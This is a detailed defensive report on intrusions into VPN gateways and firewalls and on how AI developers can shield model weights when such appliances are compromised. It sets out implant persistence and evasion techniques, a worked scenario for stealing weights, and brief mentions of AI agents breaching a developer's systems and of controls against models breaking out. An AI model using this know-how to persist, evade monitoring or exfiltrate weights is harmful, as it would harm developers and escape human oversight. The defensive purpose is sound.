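| An implant in memory only | Patch the flaw and restart | Compare memory copies from before and after |
| Files that outlast a reboot | Reimage | Compare the disk with the maker's files, from outside the device if possible |
| Changes that outlast an update | Reimage, or install an update that the maker designed to remove that particular change | Check the installed version, then examine the disk and memory again |
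| Changed start-up code | Replace the device, or use the maker's repair if there is one | Ask the maker to examine the start-up code, because owners rarely can |
| Changed settings | Enter the settings again by hand | Compare accounts and rules with a list from before the break-in |
| Passwords that the device stored or handled | Change them once the intruder is off the device | Try the old ones, and set an alert for later attempts to use them |
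| Certificates and private keys | Revoke them and issue new ones with new keys | Check that other systems refuse the old certificate |
| Service accounts | Create new ones with fewer rights and disable the old | Set an alert for any login attempt by an old account |
| Session tokens and one-time-code secrets | End all sessions and set up every user's second factor again | Check that an old session and an old code generator no longer work |

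An owner who renews a certificate can mistakenly keep the old private key, which lets an intruder who copied that key continue to impersonate the gateway. The owner also needs to revoke the old certificate, but this doesn't fully prevent impersonation because some programs never check whether a certificate has been revoked.

The user's phone and the login system calculate one-time codes from a shared secret, so anyone who copies the secret can calculate the same codes. After intruders installed the OVERSTEP implant on SonicWall's remote-access appliances, the company advised customers to reset these secrets for all users, The Record reported. OVERSTEP also changed the way the appliance started, so owners had to deal with the implant as well as the stolen secrets.

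### Barracuda's mail gateways

At the end of May 2023, the security company Barracuda told customers to replace compromised mail gateways, even fully patched ones. Rapid7 (2023) called the change of advice "fairly stunning".

The intrusions had begun at least seven months earlier. *Barracuda ESG Zero-Day Vulnerability (CVE-2023-2868) Exploited Globally by Aggressive and Skilled Actor* (Larsen, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) dates the first malicious emails to 10 October 2022. The emails exploited a flaw in how the gateway screened attached archive files, so the intruders could take over the gateway without anyone reading the message. The emails looked like badly written spam, and some still contained placeholder text. Mandiant thinks this was deliberate, since a security analyst who saw one in the spam folder would probably not investigate it.

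Barracuda discovered the intrusions on 19 May 2023, 221 days after the first known email. It patched the flaw the next day, and on 21 May it began sending updates to remove the intruders. Within about a day, the intruders altered two of their main implants so that these updates would not work. From 22 to 24 May they were active at victims in at least 16 countries. Barracuda did not announce the flaw until 23 May, so the intruders probably learned of the response from the gateways they controlled.

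The intruders also added implants to start-up scripts and lists of scheduled jobs so that the implants would survive a restart. They gave the implants names that resembled Barracuda's own services, and on some gateways they installed another program that could hide the main implant from the list of running programs.

Mandiant named the group UNC4841 and concluded with high confidence that it was spying for China. Part of the evidence was that UNC4841's servers and malware overlapped with those of other suspected Chinese groups. Mandiant suspected that the groups shared a supplier, so the overlap in servers is better evidence of which country was responsible than of which group. The choice of targets is stronger evidence. The intruders searched stored mail for messages to and from foreign ministries in South-East Asia, and trade offices and academics in Taiwan and Hong Kong. They also looked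 for the mail of people working for one government while that government was taking part in high-level diplomatic meetings.

Almost a third of the victims that Mandiant identified were government agencies. They included many small North American bodies, such as town offices and county courts, according to SecurityWeek's *Chinese APT Was Prepared for Remediation Efforts in Barracuda ESG Zero-Day Attack*. The other main victims were technology and telecommunications companies, manufacturers and educational institutions, and the group also broke into semiconductor and defence firms. Most of the known activity was in the Americas, perhaps because Barracuda has more customers there.

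#### An implant that survived replacement

On 30 May, a week after Barracuda's announcement, Mandiant first saw the group use an implant named DEPTHCHARGE, according to TechTarget's *Mandiant reveals new backdoors used in Barracuda ESG attacks*. The group installed it more quickly once Barracuda had recommended replacing the appliances. The campaign was busiest in early June, after the patch and the public warning.

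DEPTHCHARGE hid in the database that held the gateway's settings. Mandiant's *Chinese Espionage Operations Targeting The Visibility Gap* (2024) explains that backups of those settings also contained it, so an owner who restored one to a clean new gateway infected that device. Mandiant says this happened in a small number of cases. CISA, which calls the implant SUBMARINE, also found sensitive information in the database of a compromised gateway.

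About 5% of Barracuda's mail gateways were compromised, and DEPTHCHARGE was on roughly 2.64% of those, or about one in 760 of all the gateways. The group chose these victims for their value, mainly governments and technology companies, so the low average is little reassurance for an AI developer. Mandiant also found accounts that the intruders had created on about 5% of the compromised gateways. A careless owner could have copied those accounts to a new device as well.

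Replacing the gateway did not stop the group from using what it had already read. In several cases, the group found passwords in stored emails and used them to log in to the victim's webmail on the first attempt. An owner who changed only the gateway's own passwords would have missed these. CISA's *Barracuda Networks Releases Update to Address ESG Vulnerability* (2023) also warns customers who had managed the gateway with privileged company accounts, since the intruders could have captured those credentials too.

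#### Whether replacement was necessary

In August the FBI warned that the patches were ineffective and that every gateway of this type was still at risk. Mandiant, however, had found no gateways newly compromised through the flaw after 20 May. The evidence fits patches that closed the flaw but did not remove intruders already inside.

Rapid7 inferred from Barracuda's advice that the malware could survive even a complete wipe, but Mandiant's published findings don't show this. The methods Mandiant described used the operating system, scripts or the settings database, not the start-up code, so a careful reimage with settings entered by hand might have been enough. But customers couldn't inspect the operating system, the intruders were changing their implants almost daily, and Barracuda couldn't be sure it knew about all of them. Replacement was also easier for thousands of customers to get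 right. Barracuda supplied the new gateways free of charge, according to TechTarget's *Chinese nation state actor behind Barracuda ESG attacks*, so the main burdens on customers were labour and disruption.

### Fortinet firewalls that updates did not clean

A device can sometimes detect that someone has changed its software. In early 2023, several FortiGate firewalls at one customer shut down and failed to restart. They were running in a strict mode that checks the system software and shuts the device down if the check fails. The failures exposed a break-in. Fortinet found that an intruder had altered the first program to run after start-up so that it also launched an implant.

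The intruder had probably reached the firewalls through the customer's FortiManager system. On that system, the intruder had turned off the software check that runs at each start-up, then turned it back on, presumably to hide the change. Fortinet thought an advanced group was responsible and saw hints that it preferred government targets.

Mandiant has described similar malware on FortiManager and attributes it to UNC3886, a suspected Chinese espionage group. In one case, the victim blocked access to FortiManager from the internet. UNC3886 still controlled one of the firewalls, so it used that firewall to reach FortiManager and install a program that redirected the group's traffic past the block. Cleaning a management system and its firewalls separately gives an intruder the same opportunity, so it is safer to isolate all of them before cleaning any.

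#### COATHANGER

The Dutch military and civilian intelligence services disclosed another FortiGate implant in February 2024 and attributed it to a Chinese state group. They had found it on a small research network whose separation from other networks limited the damage. MITRE ATT&CK's *COATHANGER* (2024), an entry in a public catalogue of intruders' methods, dates the implant's first known use to 2023, against Dutch military and government bodies.

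According to the Dutch services, COATHANGER survives reboots and firmware upgrades. It does this partly by adding code to the first program the operating system starts and replacing that program's reboot function with its own, according to MITRE ATT&CK. A reboot command therefore runs the intruder's code before the device goes down. COATHANGER also replaces functions that other programs use to read files, which can hide it from an administrator searching the device.

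A firmware upgrade ends with a reboot, and the intruder controls the reboot function. The only way the Dutch services knew to remove the implant was to format the device, reinstall its software and reconfigure it.

#### Read access after patching

Around 10 April 2025, Fortinet disclosed that intruders around the world had kept access to FortiGate devices after their owners patched them. Mankowski (2025) explains in *Multiple FortiGate devices compromised with a persistent read-only access* that the intruders had probably entered through three known SSL VPN flaws. They left behind only a symbolic link, which works like a shortcut to another place on the disk.

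According to NCSC Ireland (2025), the intruders put a link to the main system files in a folder of language files used by the SSL VPN's web pages. The link was in a part of the disk meant for user data, which helped it escape detection, and updates did not remove it. The device could then report a new, fully patched version while the intruders could still read its files.

An intruder with read-only access to the settings file may recover the directory password stored there. Fortinet released new software versions that delete the link that provided this access, so owners didn't have to reimage their firewalls to remove it. They still had to treat everything in the settings file as stolen. Fortinet did not say who was responsible.

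### ArcaneDoor and the start-up code

In early 2024, Cisco Talos disclosed a campaign it named ArcaneDoor, in which a group it calls UAT-4356 spied on organisations through their Cisco firewalls. Talos considers the campaign state-sponsored but names no country, while SecurityWeek's *US Federal Agency’s Cisco Firewall Infected With ‘Firestarter’ Backdoor* calls it China-linked.

The ArcaneDoor group returned with better tools. In May 2025 several government agencies asked Cisco to help investigate new attacks on its ASA 5500-X firewalls. Cisco (2025) found that the intruders had used zero-days, turned off logging, intercepted administrators' commands and deliberately crashed devices to prevent analysis. It attributed the attacks to ArcaneDoor with high confidence.

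On some of the firewalls, the group had changed the start-up code. NCSC's *RayInitiator & LINE VIPER* (2025) describes the implant placed there, RayInitiator, which survived reboots and upgrades. Each time the firewall started, RayInitiator altered the operating system as the system loaded, so that the intruder could later send a second implant, LINE VIPER, disguised as part of a VPN login. LINE VIPER existed only in memory, so a restart removed it, but the intruder could send it again without exploiting a flaw.

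LINE VIPER could capture passing traffic, hide the capture from administrators, and let the intruder's devices skip the VPN login. If an administrator used the firewall's command to verify the running software, LINE VIPER returned the hash of the genuine version. If someone tried to copy the memory, the firewall restarted at once and the implant disappeared. The NCSC therefore advises owners to treat such a restart as a possible sign of LINE VIPER, then copy the memory again to look for traces of RayInitiator.

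The firewalls with altered start-up code had no Secure Boot. They were models from about 2012, and Cisco ended support for the last of them on 30 September 2025.

#### The emergency directive

On 25 September 2025, Cisco released patches and CISA issued *ED 25-03*, which required US agencies to submit a copy of the memory from every internet-facing ASA device by the end of the next day. If CISA found a compromise, the agency had to disconnect the firewall immediately but leave it powered on. Agencies had until 30 September to retire the oldest models.

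Cisco's patched software also contained a repair for the old models. The first time it started, it checked the start-up code, removed the known change if it found one, recorded this in a log file and restarted. Owners could check for that file to see whether the firewall had been infected. Cisco advised owners who suspected a break-in to reset the firewall to factory settings after the update, then re-enter every setting with new passwords, keys and certificates. Resetting before the update would have relied on software that the intruder might still control.

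The repair removed only the change that Cisco knew about, and the models it covered would soon stop receiving updates. It helped owners who needed a few weeks to buy a new firewall, but it did not justify keeping the old one.

CISA warned in *Implementation Guidance for Emergency Directive on Cisco ASA and Firepower Device Vulnerabilities* (November 2025) that some organisations believed they had updated their devices when they had not. A team should compare each device's exact software version with the maker's list of fixed releases instead of relying on a closed update ticket.

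#### FIRESTARTER

In 2025, Cisco had seen no successful attack on its newer firewalls and was highly confident that updating would break the group's attack chain. In April 2026, it acknowledged that the group had an implant for the newer models that the September 2025 updates did not remove.

CISA's *FIRESTARTER Backdoor* (2026), published jointly with Britain's NCSC, describes an intrusion at one US agency. Intruders probably broke into its Cisco Firepower device in early September 2025, before any patch existed. They used LINE VIPER to open VPN sessions as users whose accounts were no longer active, and could read the device's administrator passwords and private keys. Before 25 September they also installed a new implant, FIRESTARTER. The agency then applied the patches. About six months later, in March 2026, the intruders used FIRESTARTER to get back in and reinstall LINE VIPER.

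CISA discovered this when its monitoring of the agency's network picked up suspicious connections from the device. The firewall's own records would probably not have been enough, since CISA says FIRESTARTER produces no log events that would reveal it to ordinary monitoring.

According to Talos, FIRESTARTER normally runs only in memory, having deleted its files from the disk, but it can survive a restart. When the device begins an orderly shutdown, it signals its programs to stop. FIRESTARTER then writes a copy of itself to the disk, under a name that looks like a log file, and adds that copy to a start-up list. After the restart, the copy runs, loads itself into memory, restores the original list and deletes the evidence.

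Secure Boot did not prevent this, probably because it protects the start-up code and FIRESTARTER changed a list that the device reads later. If someone pulls out the power cable, however, the device sends no signal, so FIRESTARTER cannot write its copy and is lost with everything else in memory.

### Pulling the plug or reimaging

Cisco and CISA disagree about how to use this weakness. CISA tells organisations that confirm an infection to unplug the device while it is running, wait one minute and reconnect it. CISA considers this the only way to remove the implant's persistence. Many firewalls have two power supplies, which must be disconnected at the same time.

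Cisco agrees that unplugging the device works but doesn't recommend it, because a sudden loss of power can damage the disk or leave the device unable to start. It strongly prefers reimaging. Talos says reimaging can remove FIRESTARTER from every affected device, and that on some devices an administrator can instead stop the implant's process and then restart the device.

A team can combine the two remedies by copying the memory, unplugging the device, and then reimaging it. Cutting the power removes the implant before the reinstallation begins, and reimaging removes anything else the intruder left on the disk. Damage to the files on the disk matters less because the team is about to erase them, but the device may still fail to start, so a spare should be ready.

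Unplugging a device too early destroys evidence. CISA told federal agencies to submit a copy of the device's memory and wait for instructions before cutting the power. FedRAMP was stricter with cloud providers. It required them to unplug every affected internet-facing device by 29 April 2026, even if they had found no sign of an intruder, but advised them to collect logs first (FedRAMP, 2026).

CISA's *04/23/2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026) answer some practical questions from state and local governments. Owners of paired firewalls, where one takes over if the other fails, can unplug them one at a time to avoid an outage. Owners whose memory copies were clean in September had to repeat the check, because nobody could look for FIRESTARTER then. Cisco also published a command that looks for the implant's process. The command is a quick first check, but it can't confirm or rule out the implant,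 because the intruder can change the process name and a harmless process sometimes has the same name.

Unplugging the device removes FIRESTARTER and implants that exist only in memory. It would not have removed RayInitiator, which was already in the start-up code, or the link on the FortiGate firewalls.

### Replacing a device or resetting it

Reimaging usually takes a day or two of work. A new physical firewall adds the purchase price and perhaps a wait for delivery. In return, the owner no longer has to worry about altered start-up code or an implant that the maker hasn't discovered yet.

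Suppose replacing a firewall costs $20,000 more than reimaging it, and an intruder who stayed would cost the company $20 million. Replacement is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of an intruder remaining by more than 0.1 percentage points. The answer depends heavily on whether the team has actually found an implant:

| Situation | Chance of an implant | Chance that it survives reimaging | Chance that one remains | Better choice |
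|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed implant | 100% | 5% | 5% | Replace |
| Unpatched for a week, no signs of entry | 10% | 5% | 0.5% | Replace |
| General worry after a warning | 1% | 5% | 0.05% | Reimage |

These probabilities are guesses, and the 5% should vary with the device. It could be much lower for a model with Secure Boot if the maker has studied the implant and says that reimaging removes it, and much higher for an old model without Secure Boot. The calculation also assumes that a new device removes all the remaining risk, which isn't true if the owner restores old settings or the intruder has already moved to a server.

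A company with only one firewall may have to choose based on how much downtime it can tolerate. If a new firewall takes a week to arrive, the company can reimage the old one, use it for that week under close monitoring and then replace it. This would be unwise if the intruder may have altered the start-up code, and a temporary virtual firewall or a rented device would be safer. A company with a pair of firewalls can work on one while the other carries the traffic. It has to check the settings that the two share, because an intruder's account on one may be copied to the other.

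The choice is much easier with a virtual appliance, because the owner can save the old machine's disk and memory as evidence, delete the machine and create a new one from the maker's image in about an hour. Cisco lists its virtual firewalls among the products that FIRESTARTER's persistence method does not affect. The server that runs the virtual appliance also needs to be checked, because groups such as UNC5221 have moved from gateways to those servers.

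The AI developer with 300 staff would probably find rebuilding the settings the hardest part of replacing its firewall. After several years, a firewall may have hundreds of rules, and few people will remember why each one exists. The team could save a lot of time by exporting the old settings as readable text and copying over only the rules that someone can explain. An up-to-date list of rules and accounts, written before any break-in and kept off the firewall, would shorten the work further.

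A new device may come with months-old software that contains known flaws, so the team should update it before connecting it to the internet. The old device is still useful as evidence, and Mandiant recommends making a forensic copy. Most of Barracuda's physical gateways had two removable drives that held the same data. If the maker wants the old device back, the team should copy the drives before sending it.

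## Protecting model weights when an edge appliance is compromised

A team can't clean or replace a compromised gateway until it detects the intruder, and the BRICKSTORM intruders went undetected for more than a year on average. An AI developer therefore needs a network in which someone who controls the gateway still can't copy the weights. After a theft, a company can change its passwords, but it can't make stolen weights useless. Whoever has them can run the model and, as Google DeepMind (2025) points out, can remove most of its safeguards.

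### What a developer has at its edge

AI developers publish much more about their security goals than about their equipment. None of the leading developers appears to name the makers of its VPN gateways, office firewalls or load balancers. This is sensible, because an attacker who knew the product could wait for its next flaw. Public documents still give a rough idea of what equipment the developers use.

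Anthropic has published the clearest information on staff access. According to its February 2026 risk report, only approved, company-managed devices can log in to systems that hold weights, and sensitive systems reject requests from outside approved network locations. For someone working from home, an approved location usually means an office network, a VPN gateway or an access broker, but Anthropic does not say which it uses. Since 2014, Google has described how its staff reach internal applications through an access broker instead of a VPN.

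Little is publicly known about developers' office networks, but the weights are in data centres, often ones owned by other companies. Anthropic offers its main models directly and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and a version for US government users runs in Amazon's classified clouds. It is also building its own data centres and has reportedly agreed to rent 460 megawatts of capacity at a single campus for six years, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. A server has to load the weights to run the model, so copies are probably behind several companies' edge appliances, and the developer may not be able to inspect all of those appliances.

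Any public AI service also needs load balancers. An intruder who controls one could read prompts and replies if the load balancer decrypts them, and could copy API keys, the secret strings that customers' programs use to log in. A load balancer doesn't need to store weights, but it connects to servers that do.

Suppliers add links that are easy to overlook. About 50,000 people at outside vendors had access to the platforms Anthropic uses to collect human feedback on its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Every developer also depends on other companies' software for sales, recruitment and IT support.

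No AI developer appears to have disclosed a break-in through an edge appliance, and no government or security company seems to have named an AI developer as the victim of one. This is weak evidence that no such break-in has happened, because Mandiant and Volexity both list technology firms among the victims of gateway attacks but rarely name them, and a developer might not know about a break-in if its gateway recorded nothing.

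### Two research networks that intruders entered

The nearest public comparisons are intrusions into two research networks. One network was at the Dutch Ministry of Defence, where Chinese state intruders got in through a FortiGate firewall and left the COATHANGER implant on it. The Dutch intelligence services reported that the network had fewer than 50 users, who worked on unclassified research with two outside institutes. The intruders explored the network and copied a list of user accounts from its directory server. The services said the intrusion's effects were limited because the network was separate from the ministry's other networks.

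Intruders also broke into NERVE, a network that the research non-profit MITRE ran to give researchers shared storage, computing power and virtual servers for unclassified work. MITRE blamed a Chinese state group, which used two Ivanti zero-days to bypass the network's second login factor. Cybersecurity Help's *MITRE discloses security breach via Ivanti zero-days* explains that the intruders took over existing sessions, then used a compromised administrator account to reach the VMware system that ran NERVE's virtual servers.

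Control of that system gave the intruders much more than the gateway had. *Infiltrating Defenses* (Crumpton and Clancy, 2024) describes how the intruders created their own virtual machines on MITRE's equipment. An administrator would not have seen these machines on the usual management screen. According to Origina's *Exploiting VMware*, the administrator logins also came from an address inside NERVE, so a rule that blocked outside addresses would not have stopped them.

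The break-in at MITRE began in late December 2023, according to a news report reposted by Vulners, but MITRE discovered it only in April 2024. In between, MITRE followed advice from Ivanti and the US government on securing the gateway, but by then the intruders had moved into its VMware systems and no longer needed the gateway. MITRE admitted that it had missed this move and that its measures were "clearly insufficient", according to The Stack's *MITRE attack strikes a NERVE after Ivanti to VMware pivot*.

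Network separation protected the rest of the organisation at both the Dutch ministry and MITRE. NERVE was separate from MITRE's main corporate network. The intruders tried to get into the corporate network too, but MITRE found no sign that they succeeded.

The two intrusions differed in what the intruders could do inside the research network. At MITRE, they could go from the gateway to the system that managed all the virtual servers and log in with a stolen administrator account. That account would have been much less useful if the system had accepted logins only from a few dedicated computers. The Dutch report mentions nothing similar, perhaps because a network with fewer than 50 users had less to take over.

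An AI developer can't rely on the kind of separation that helped these two victims, because its most valuable files, the model weights, are on the research network. Separating that network from the rest of the company would protect payroll and email from an intruder who had entered the research side, but it wouldn't protect the weights. The developer needs another boundary inside the research network, around the machines that hold the weights.

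Two cases can't show how much a boundary reduces the risk. Nobody knows how hard the Dutch ministry's intruders tried to go further, or whether other targets mattered more to them. Both accounts come from the victims or their governments, and both networks held unclassified work. An organisation whose network separation failed completely would also have good reasons not to disclose it.

### From RAND's study to a draft standard

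Most of the vocabulary for this problem comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the American research organisation RAND. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues identified 38 ways to attack weights and estimated which kinds of attacker could carry out each. According to Hogan Lovells' *Picking AI's Brain*, the first of the study's nine categories is running unauthorised code, which includes exploiting known flaws and zero-days, and the second is using compromised credentials. An intruder can use either method to enter through a gateway. Other categories cover physical access, supply chains and the recruitment or coercion of staff.

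The study also defined five security levels according to the attackers each should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 3 criminal syndicates and insiders, level 4 standard operations by the most capable states, and level 5 those states' top-priority operations. The study recommended keeping copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems and giving fewer people access. Both measures help when a gateway is compromised, because the attacker can use fewer machines and accounts to get to the weights.

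A non-profit task force has since drafted requirements for the top level in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). It assumes an attacker with about 1,000 skilled people, several years and a budget of up to $1 billion. Under the draft, the network on which a developer builds, trains and internally uses its most capable models would have no outside connections, so an intruder on the company's VPN gateway would have no route to it.

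Inside that network, the weights would sit in "weight enclaves", each in a single building and running only approved software. Hardware would cap how fast data can leave an enclave, and anything too large to send at that rate would travel on encrypted physical media. The cap would slow a theft that had got past every other defence unnoticed.

The design still has edge devices. If the isolated network spans several sites, each link between them needs encryptors. The draft requires at least two in series, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic. The task force says it is an open question whether even this would be enough against a state. It hopes developers could reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029.

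RAND and the US standards agency NIST are also working on this problem. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a level 5 site for running trained models, with data diodes, which physically let data flow in only one direction. NIST published a draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), in July. The agenda of a NIST (2026) workshop that month included a RAND standard for level 3, which more companies could meet soon.

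### What the developers now claim

Anthropic aims to protect its most capable models from criminals, activists and corporate spies. Its February report puts states' targeted programmes out of scope, along with sophisticated insiders and about ten non-state groups that can develop new attacks with zero-days. Six months later, the company said that no leading AI developer could stop such state attackers, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the document of that name.

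A criminal may have carried out the October 2026 attack on fully patched Ivanti gateways, so a developer that plans only for criminals rather than states should still assume that some criminals can take over a fully patched gateway.

Google sets its security goals in RAND's terms. In the April 2026 version of its framework, it set a new "Security Level 2+" for models with serious potential for misuse, adding protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. iTnews reported in *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection* that Google sets level 4 for models that could fully automate the work of any of its AI research teams. These levels describe the protection Google thinks a model needs and are not evidence from an outside test that the protection is in place.

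OpenAI tightened its security controls while developing its Astra model. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists isolated test environments, restricted network access, stronger encryption of weights and more monitoring. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* links the changes to a recent security incident and the model's own hacking ability. The controls seem meant mainly to keep a model from breaking out, but blocking outgoing connections also makes it harder for an intruder to steal the weights.

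Anthropic made similar changes in 2026. Its computing clusters now block all outgoing traffic by default, its internal services must verify each other's identity before communicating, and fewer accounts have standing access to weights, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

The table lists the main controls these companies have described and what would happen to each if an intruder controlled the VPN gateway. The companies don't publish enough detail to settle this, so each outcome depends on a condition an assessor would have to check.

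| Control | Developer | With a hostile gateway |
|---|---|---|
| Network cap on outgoing data | Anthropic | Holds if another device enforces it, next to the weights |
| Outgoing traffic blocked by default | Anthropic | Holds if the cluster enforces it and the gateway is not an allowed destination |
| Second employee approves access | Anthropic | Holds for requests, but not for accounts with standing access |
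| Only approved devices can log in | Anthropic | Holds if the weight system checks the device itself |
| Hardware security keys | Anthropic | Protect the login, but not a session token that the gateway can read |
| Hourly re-authentication | Anthropic | Weak, because the intruder can collect a new token every hour |
| Requests only from approved locations | Anthropic | Fails if the gateway's address is on the approved list |
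| Separation between parts of the network | Anthropic | Fails if the compromised appliance enforces it |
| Only approved software on staff devices | Anthropic | Holds, and helps if the gateway sends malware to laptops |
| Encrypted weights | OpenAI | Holds against copied files, but not against an account allowed to decrypt them |

The approved-locations control is the easiest to overestimate, because an intruder on the gateway can send requests from inside the approved area, as the intruders at MITRE did. Anthropic says the control is meant to make stolen tokens useless from an attacker's own machines, and it probably works well for that.

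### Sixty days on the gateway

Suppose an intruder uses a zero-day to take over an AI developer's VPN gateway and stays for 60 days, which is less time than MITRE's intruders had. The weights of the developer's best model are files totalling 2 terabytes. The figures in this example are invented, though Anthropic describes its weights as "multi-terabyte".

In a flat network, any machine can contact any other. On the first day, the intruder reads the directory password stored on the gateway and starts collecting passwords as staff type them. Within a week, the intruder has a researcher's password. The storage server accepts any research account, so the intruder can read the weights.

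The gateway normally carries heavy traffic, so the intruder limits the transfer to 200 megabits per second to avoid attention. At that rate, copying the two terabytes of weights (16 million megabits) takes 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours. The intruder has the model by day 10 and can spend the remaining 50 days on source code, email and each new version of the model.

The second network costs more to run. A separate identity service handles logins, so the gateway stores no directory password and never receives what staff type when they log in. Connections to internal systems have their own encryption beyond the gateway. As CISA's *Threat Actors Exploit Multiple Vulnerabilities in Ivanti Connect Secure* advises, the developer restricts the gateway's outgoing connections and lets only ordinary accounts use the VPN. The weights sit in an environment with its own login, which requires a hardware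 key, an approved device and a colleague's consent. A separate device limits data leaving that environment to 1 megabit per second.

The zero-day still works, so the first day begins the same way. The intruder finds VPN session tokens and can see which staff connect to which systems and when, but can't read the traffic. With an employee's token, the intruder can reach whatever the VPN's rules allow that employee to reach, and can look for unpatched servers there. Those servers have endpoint agents and send their logs elsewhere, so the intruder risks detection with every attempt, which wasn't the case on the gateway.

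Suppose the intruder is lucky and takes over an engineer's laptop on day 20. The device check and the hardware key provide little protection, because the intruder is using the engineer's own laptop while the engineer is logged in. A second person must still approve the request for the weights. If a busy colleague approves it on day 30, the cap on outgoing data is the only safeguard left.

At 1 megabit per second, the intruder can copy only 324 gigabytes in the remaining 30 days, or 16% of the model. That copy won't work because most of the weights are missing.

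The cap gives less protection than this suggests, because a thief can compress the weights and an intruder may stay much longer than 60 days. Storing each number in 4 bits instead of 16 shrinks the files to a quarter of their size, usually with only a modest loss of quality.

| Speed of the transfer | Full copy, 2 terabytes | Compressed copy, 0.5 terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 200 megabits per second | 22 hours | 6 hours |
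| 3.2 megabits per second | 58 days | 14 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 46 days |
| 0.1 megabits per second | 5 years | 463 days |

If outbound traffic were capped at 1 megabit per second, an intruder who reached the weights on day 10 could finish taking a compressed copy before day 60. The BRICKSTORM intruders stayed for an average of 393 days. The cap would have to be close to 0.1 megabits per second, or about a gigabyte a day, to prevent a complete copy from leaving in that time. That may be enough for a research group that needs only results and charts from the protected environment.

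A cap on outgoing data would not be enough to protect a public service. A service that sends out a million tokens (fragments of words) per second, at about four bytes each, needs 32 megabits per second just for its answers. A thief who could use a tenth of that traffic unnoticed would have a full copy of the model in 58 days, or a compressed one in two weeks. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their cap works only if the model is much larger than the output the service has to send. A public service therefore also needs a check that outgoing data really consists of answers to customers, and the load balancer can't be trusted to do this if it may be compromised too.

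A bandwidth cap also does little to protect small secrets. A 10-megabyte document explaining how the developer trained its model would pass through a 1-megabit-per-second connection in 80 seconds. The BRICKSTORM intruders downloaded whole source code repositories, and an AI developer's rivals might learn nearly as much from its code and research notes as from its weights. Those files need their own strict access rules.

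The second network would slow research as well as theft. In May 2026, Anthropic said in its public safety roadmap that it doubted isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security, mostly to measure how much productivity would suffer, and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. Its target for hardening its systems more broadly is July 2027. Thiergart and colleagues also warn that their rules might prevent anyone from training one model across several distant sites.

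### The case for worrying more about people and suppliers

Some security specialists would spend the money on other defenses. A state that wants a developer's weights can bribe an engineer, get an agent hired or enter through a supplier, all without needing a flaw in a gateway. By the rough estimate given earlier, only about one in six state intrusions starts with an exploited edge appliance.

Anthropic's experience in 2026 supports this view. On 26 October the security start-up Cathedral said its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*). The agents got in through third-party software for sales, personnel and IT administration and, according to Cathedral, reached salary details, meeting transcripts and internal messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Cathedral was testing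 under an Anthropic programme that lets outsiders look for flaws.

Anthropic confirmed that the agents had entered a limited set of systems, but said they never reached weights, source code or customers' conversations. It said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. The company also accused Cathedral of overstating the danger and not disclosing all of its tests. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum.

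The case is good evidence that ordinary business software can be a fast way into an AI developer, but much weaker evidence about the security of the weights. The agents did not reach the weights, but this doesn't prove that the separation works, because Cathedral held back and nobody tested how far a determined thief could have gone from those systems. Internal messages can still help a thief, for example by showing who approves access to the weights and how staff phrase their requests.

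Suppliers' staff are another route. The Next Web describes a case that came to light in April 2026, in which a few contractors at Anthropic's data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key. The key let them use models outside their assigned work, including the unreleased Mythos Preview for about two weeks, but they did not obtain weights. Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip, so its own monitoring was not enough.

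These cases probably mean that edge appliances are not a developer's most common problem. They don't establish how common each threat is relative to others, because the public record contains so few incidents at AI developers and includes only those that someone detected or chose to announce. A contractor who misuses a key leaves records on the developer's own servers, while an intruder on a gateway may leave none.

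The disagreement matters less for spending than it first seems, because two controls placed around the weights, a second person's approval and a cap on outgoing data, work against a bribed engineer and a compromised supplier as well as a compromised gateway. They should come first in the budget, ahead of controls that protect only the gateway, such as replacing it with a better product. Cheap gateway fixes, such as removing an administrator's password from the device, are still worth doing at once.

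### Questions for an outside assessor

An assessor with a few days at an AI developer will learn more from demonstrations than from policies. These questions can all be answered with a test, a record or a named person:

1. Starting from each edge appliance's own address, which systems respond? The assessor should watch someone try it, since network diagrams are often out of date.
2. Which passwords, keys and session tokens does each appliance store or handle in readable form, and what does each of them open?
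3. Does any system that holds weights accept a request partly because it comes from the gateway's address or an office network?
4. From which computers can someone administer the virtualisation and cloud systems? At MITRE, an intruder coming from the gateway could do it.
5. How many copies of the weights exist, including those at cloud providers, and who is responsible for the edge appliances in front of each copy?
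6. Which people and automated accounts can read the weights without anyone else's approval?
7. Which device limits outgoing data, what is the limit, and how long would a compressed copy of the newest model take to leave? If the answer is shorter than the company's log retention, the copy could leave while the logs still covered the theft, so someone must also be watching for it.
8. Which suppliers have a login, an API key or a permanent connection, and when did the developer last cancel one that nobody needed?
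9. If an intruder had controlled the gateway for the past year, which records on other systems would show it, and who has looked at them?
10. Who can disconnect the gateway at three in the morning, and how would staff work the next day?
11. Has the developer ever found an intruder on an edge appliance? The public record can't answer this, but an assessor bound by confidentiality can ask.
12. Has the developer ever given a team of testers full control of the gateway and 60 days to reach the weights, and how far did they get?
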